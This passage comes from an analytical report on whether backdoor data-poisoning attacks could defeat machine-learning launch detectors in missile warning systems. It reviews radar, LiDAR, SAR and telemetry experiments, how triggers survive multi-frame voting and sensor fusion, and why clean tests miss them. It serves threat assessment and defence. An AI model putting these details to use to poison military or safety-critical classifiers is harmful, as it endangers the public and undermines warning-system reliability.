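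The amount of poisoned data is easier to compare. Kotowski and colleagues altered about 3% of the original dataset, but half the data in the training that planted the backdoor was poisoned. They took a clean model and trained it further on two segments of equal length, one clean and one poisoned. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) poisoned 10% to 40% of the data for a classifier of equipment faults. The trigger greatly lowered the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms. The main comparison averages over the four poisoning rates, so it does not show whether 10% would have been enough. A low F1 score also does not show whether the model made the particular errors a backdoor is meant to cause.

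Small collections make poisoning both easier and riskier for the attacker. Dichter's launch classifier uses 122 flights, so poisoning 10% of them means altering only 12 records. But each flight is a public event with a known date, maker and destination, and one person could check all 122 records in a few days. Nobody could look through the 54,000 simulated range profiles per aircraft that Chen and colleagues used. Dichter's method also has no trained weights, so it cannot learn a general rule about a trigger, though this protection was probably unintended.

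False labels would be harder to introduce than in most of the experiments. When a simulator produces the data, the same program creates the object and writes the label. When a real rocket flies, other sensors and often a public announcement confirm what it was. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes an attack on a classifier that recognises vehicles by sound. The attack requires a compromised supplier or annotation company, or a malicious insider, and that condition is hard to meet for a defence ministry's data.

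An attacker who doesn't control the labels would need a clean-label attack. The hidden-trigger attack on radio signals shows that these can work on sensor data, but it required poisoning 20% of the training set and knowing the receiver's network, and that network had to distinguish only two modulations. No clean-label backdoor seems to have been published for time series that describe movement.

### Through the sensor and the processing

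The two hardware experiments worked at distances where a radar can easily detect a small reflector. At 2 metres, Bi and colleagues' larger plate, 10 centimetres wide, spans about 3 degrees. A long-range radar's one-degree beam is about 3.5 kilometres wide at a range of 200 kilometres. A warhead and everything near it would fall within a single beam, so the radar would not produce range-angle maps comparable to the gesture system's.

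In the gesture system, the trigger survived three Fourier transforms and a step that removes stationary clutter, so heavy signal processing does not necessarily destroy a trigger. A warning system adds steps that the backdoor experiments lack, such as a tracking filter between the sensor and the model. With α set to 0.5, an α-β tracking filter passes only half of a sudden disturbance in one measurement on to the position estimate. None of the experiments used infrared data.

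An attacker without access to the victim's recordings might have to prepare with simulated ones. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* measures how much this weakens an evasion attack. The experiments use SAMPLE, a US Air Force dataset with 1,345 measured SAR images of ten military vehicles, each paired with a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle. The researchers trained eleven victim networks on the measured images. Acting as the attacker, they trained a surrogate network on the simulated images and used it to compute a small change to each one (at most 16 on a scale of 255). They then added each change to the paired measured image and counted any wrong answer from a victim network as a success.

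The table gives the average success rate of one standard attack with three surrogate designs. The last column uses the researchers' own method for improving a surrogate without measured data. The method trains the surrogate further to respond the same way to a simulated image and a noisy copy of it, then smooths the network's internal functions.

| Surrogate design | Accuracy of the simulation-trained surrogate on measured images | Success, surrogate trained on measured images | Success, surrogate trained on simulated images | Success, simulated images and improved surrogate |
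|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 66.5% | 51.9% | 25.0% | 47.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 58.3% | 49.6% | 17.6% | 46.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 45.6% | 53.4% | 39.0% | 52.7% |

With ResNet-18 and stronger attack algorithms, training the surrogate on simulated instead of measured images cut the best success rate by nearly half, from 79.5% to 42.5%. The improved surrogate raised the stronger algorithm's success rate to 56.2%. Random noise of the same size fooled the victim models less than 0.2% of the time, so the attacks exploited something the simulated and measured images have in common.

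The researchers applied each change to a measured image taken from the matching angle. This made the attack easier, because a real attacker would have to predict the angle. They also trained the victim models on all 1,345 measured images and then attacked those same images, so the results do not show how well the attack would work on new ones.

These figures are only indirect evidence about backdoors. An evasion attacker has to guess which patterns the victim model already responds to, and a surrogate trained on simulated images predicts those patterns poorly. A backdoor attacker trains the victim model to respond to the trigger, so the trigger only has to look similar in training and in use. The LiDAR experiment with the painted plate is better evidence on that point, because it inserted a simulated trigger into real recordings and attacks with the real plate then succeeded more than 90%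 of the time. The SAR results matter more for attacks that use a surrogate to design the trigger, as *NARCISSUS* does to avoid changing labels.

The first column of the table shows the same gap between simulated and measured data as the aircraft range profiles did. The surrogates scored above 99.9% on simulated images and between 46% and 66% on measured ones. A military would therefore have good reason to test a simulation-trained model on real data, but the test probably would not include the trigger.

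### Short inputs and rare launches

A trigger is harder to hide in a short track because there are fewer values to change. Jiang and colleagues found that in time series the clean signal tends to overwhelm a simple trigger during training, which is why they trained the trigger and the classifier together. Each single heartbeat in their data has 140 values, while a boost-phase track with 20 radar measurements of height and speed has 40. By the earlier formula, changes to the track would have to be almost twice as large as changes to a heartbeat for a classifier to detect them equally well, and a larger change to an object's apparent height or speed is more likely to look physically impossible.

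For midcourse models that take micro-Doppler spectrograms as input, the results on radar images and on the spectrograms used in RF fingerprinting are more relevant than those on heartbeats. A spectrogram has thousands of values, and a network processes it as an image.

Launches are also rare, while most backdoor experiments use classes of similar size. If 50 of the 100,000 samples in a test set are launches, a detector that misses every launch can still be 99.95% accurate. *Poisoned Acoustics* describes an attack that exploits this weakness of overall accuracy. The attacker relabels some recordings of trucks as cars, without adding a trigger, so that the model mistakes trucks for cars while its overall accuracy stays high. A second version adds a digital trigger to the spectrogram, a white square of 12 by 12 pixels that a real truck would not produce.

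Rarity also weakens one of the simplest label checks, counting the samples in each class. If a few samples of a rare class are labeled as a very common one, the common class hardly grows. A defender can still inspect 50 launches individually, though not the other 99,950 samples.

Experts often raise a related worry about missing data. In Breaking Defense (2025), the defence analyst Paul Scharre asks, "What is the training data set we have for nuclear war?" Su and colleagues note how few nuclear crises there have been to learn from. Both points concern software that advises leaders in a crisis. A launch detector instead needs examples of rockets. Space launches and missile tests provide hundreds, although very few show a mass attack.

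### Decisions made from many frames

A single frame rarely decides anything in a warning system. Suppose the system declares a launch only if at least 8 of 10 consecutive frames indicate one, and that a trigger succeeds in each frame with probability p. If the frames are independent, the probability that the trigger produces a false launch is

$$P=\sum_{k=8}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{10-k}$$

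The attack on the gesture radar succeeded 84% of the time with optimised frames and plate position, and 48% of the time without them. If p is 84%, voting lowers the success rate only slightly, to a P of about 79%. If p is 48%, P falls to about 4%. These figures are only an illustration, because Bi and colleagues measured the two values of p on whole recordings of 32 frames.

The 4% figure holds only if the trigger's success in each frame is independent of the others. Random noise differs from frame to frame, but a trigger that stays in view looks much the same in all ten, so whatever makes it fail in one frame, such as an awkward angle, will probably make it fail in the next. Suppose the angle is favourable in half of all attempts, with a success rate of 90% per frame, and unfavourable in the rest, with a rate of 6%. The average per-frame rate is still 48%, but the attack now survives the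 vote in 93% of favourable attempts, or about 46% of attempts overall. If the trigger always succeeds or fails in all ten frames together, the vote has no effect and P equals p.

Bi and colleagues' results support this reasoning. Their network already combines 32 frames before classifying a gesture, but a plate that stayed in view throughout the gesture still caused a misclassification.

A voting rule also protects much better against false alarms than against missed launches. Even if every untriggered frame registers the launch correctly, three failed frames out of ten are enough to keep the count below eight. If each frame independently has a 48% chance of failing, this happens 93% of the time. Requiring fewer frames would reduce the risk of a missed launch but produce more false alarms, a trade-off that designers of warning systems face even without an attack.

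### A second sensor

Adding a different kind of sensor can prevent false launch detections that adding more frames cannot. Suppose a trigger makes the infrared vote come out as a launch 79% of the time but has no effect on radar, and that the radar wrongly confirms a launch once in a thousand cases. If the system requires both sensors to agree, the attack produces a false detection 0.08% of the time. If the radar's model also had a backdoor with a 79% chance of responding in the same event, the rate would be about 63% if the two responses were independent and up to 79% if they coincided. Requiring agreement also makes it easier to cause a missed launch, because an attacker needs to defeat only one sensor.

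The sensors also have to reach separate decisions, because a backdoor in a model that takes data from two sensors can override both. One of the four detectors in the painted-plate experiment combined LiDAR with a camera, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Bi and colleagues suggest adding cameras or LiDAR as a defence for their gesture radar, but warn that similar physical backdoors exist for those sensors too. The US defence research agency DARPA runs a programme called SABER to test military AI against attacks. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA tells bidders that the testers will need to consider effects on multiple sensors.

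*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Pathfinder, a North American air defence tool that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Previously the data stayed in separate systems, so operators could not see the whole situation. The merged picture helps them assess threats faster but, as with FORGE, shared software makes the sensors' data less independent. Mishra and Reiner do not say that Pathfinder decides whether a launch has taken place.

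In September 1983, the Soviet warning system misread sunbeams passing through clouds as five American intercontinental missiles, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). Five independent errors at once would have been extremely unlikely, but these had a common cause. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the alarm because an American attack would hardly begin with five missiles and because the system was new, neither of which he learned from the sensor data. Human judgement of this kind works best against errors that look implausible, which an attacker would try to avoid producing.

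### Rating the support

In the table, "strong" would mean an experiment met the condition with a launch or track model, or with a very similar one and real sensor data. "Partial" means experiments met it only in simulation or on other kinds of data. "Absent" means the experiments assumed the condition or did not test it.

| Condition | Closest experiment | Warning case, from the attacker's side | Support |
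|---|---|---|---|
| Access to training | Spacecraft telemetry (Kotowski and colleagues) | Harder | Absent |
| Poisoning rate | Spacecraft telemetry (Kotowski and colleagues) | Fewer samples to alter, but easier to inspect | Partial |
| Control of labels | Hidden trigger in radio signals (Huang, Liu and Wang) | Harder | Partial |
| Trigger survives sensor and processing | Gesture radar (Bi and colleagues) | Harder | Partial for radar, absent for infrared |
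| Number of input values | Heartbeats and other short series (Jiang and colleagues) | Harder for short tracks, similar for spectrograms | Partial |
| Class imbalance | Vehicle sounds (*Poisoned Acoustics*) | Easier to hide in overall accuracy | Absent at the rarity of launches |
| Decision from many frames | Gesture radar (Bi and colleagues) | Harder, but much less so if the trigger persists | Partial |

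No condition has strong support. Multiplying the ratings would not give a probability of success, because the conditions depend on one another. For example, an attacker who controlled the whole training process could set both the labels and the poisoning rate.

### What a clean test can establish

Developers normally test a model on inputs it has not seen. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting n independent inputs right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

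$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 trials and no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%, but only for inputs like those in the test. If none of the 300 contained the trigger, a model that fails on every triggered input would get the same perfect score as a clean one. More clean trials would lower the limit but would not measure the error rate on triggered inputs, unless the trigger occurred by accident.

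*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) makes the same point about image classifiers. In some of the sensor experiments, the attack did noticeably lower clean accuracy, so a tester who knew what accuracy to expect might catch a clumsy attack.

When events are rare, even a good test result on clean data is weak evidence of accuracy. A classifier that correctly identified all nine suborbital flights in Dichter's collection could still have an error rate as high as 28% at the same level of confidence.

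Testing with triggers would be far more informative, but the tester does not know which trigger to look for. Finding it may require a lot of help. Participants in the telemetry competition received a clean version of the model, the length of the trigger and a description of how the backdoor behaves. An auditor might have the clean version, if the developer had only updated an existing model, but would have to guess the rest. Kotowski and colleagues add that an apparent trigger may have an innocent cause, since new command sequences and unusual manoeuvres can also leave patterns in a model. They therefore want methods that reconstruct the pattern, so that engineers can judge whether someone planted it.

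### The case for concern

The best argument for concern is that backdoors work on many kinds of data. Networks have learned triggers in photographs, radio signals, radar maps, laser scans, heartbeats and spacecraft telemetry, and the theory of why training builds in a trigger does not depend on what the data represent. It would be surprising if a neural network that classifies tracks were immune, provided that someone had put a consistent and sufficiently strong trigger in its training data. Tests on clean data would probably not reveal the backdoor, and an error could have far worse consequences than in any of the systems tested so far.

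Several institutions take the threat seriously. In a 2024 background paper for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh lists data poisoning among the reasons nuclear-armed states might hesitate to adopt machine learning. Chernavskikh calls defences against such attacks generally inadequate and says that strengthening them often makes a system worse at detecting new threats. That trade-off would be especially bad for missile warning, where new kinds of missile are a main reason to want machine learning. Su and colleagues report that states worry about corrupted training data in nuclear decision support because the systems are too opaque for users to notice the effect. MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training Data*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to space missions, covers models for onboard detection and classification and names clean-label backdoors as one variant.

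*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, a post from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, argues that the United States should covertly poison adversaries' AI systems and calls the strategy "operationally viable". A government that accepted this argument would have far more time, money and intelligence for an attack than any of the university groups in these experiments.

These are judgements about plausibility, and none of the passages that make them reports an experiment on a warning model. The catalogue entry shows that analysts consider the attack possible, but not how often it would work. INSS describes detection and defence as weak relative to the scale of the problem, which agrees with the mixed results of standard defences on radio signals. But those defences mostly had to work on a finished model or an untrusted dataset, and a military that controlled its own data could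 do more.

### The case for doubt

DARPA's *SABER* page says that researchers have usually tested attacks under much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, and that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings. The agency concludes that the operational risks "remain largely unknown", which is a reason to distrust confident predictions in either direction. DARPA is paying for research into the question, but the results may not cover missile warning. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, the two contractors will assess autonomous ground and aerial systems that could enter service within one to three years.

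More fundamentally, there may be no trained model to attack. Chernavskikh writes that missile early-warning systems use rule-based AI to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the information to human operators for validation. Programmers write the rules, so poisoned training data cannot change them. Mishra and Reiner say the same and add that planners have historically preferred nuclear systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. The two sources are not independent, because Mishra and Reiner cite Chernavskikh on early warning, and Chernavskikh cites a 2023 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation. The claim fits the lack of any public evidence for a trained launch detector, but it rests on one report about systems that governments keep secret.

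It also describes the present better than the future. Chernavskikh reports that some experts expect states to keep rule-based methods in the nuclear domain because the consequences of failure are so severe. The same paper mentions American work on using advanced AI to track hypersonic missiles, and Rhombus Power, a company that claims to have alerted US government customers to imminent North Korean launches. Predicting a launch from intelligence is a different task from detecting one with an infrared sensor, and a wrong prediction may do less harm if the warning sensors can still show that it is wrong.

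Even with a trained model in place, an attacker would have to meet all the conditions in the table at once, and most of the experiments meet only one or two. The gesture radar experiment used a physical trigger, but with false labels and at a range of 2 metres. The hidden radio trigger attack used correct labels, but the trigger was added to stored recordings. The telemetry models used real spacecraft data, but the organisers ran the training themselves. The success rates in those papers are therefore a poor estimate of what an outsider could achieve against a military warning system. Even if the trigger worked, an independent radar and a sceptical operator might still stop the false alarm.
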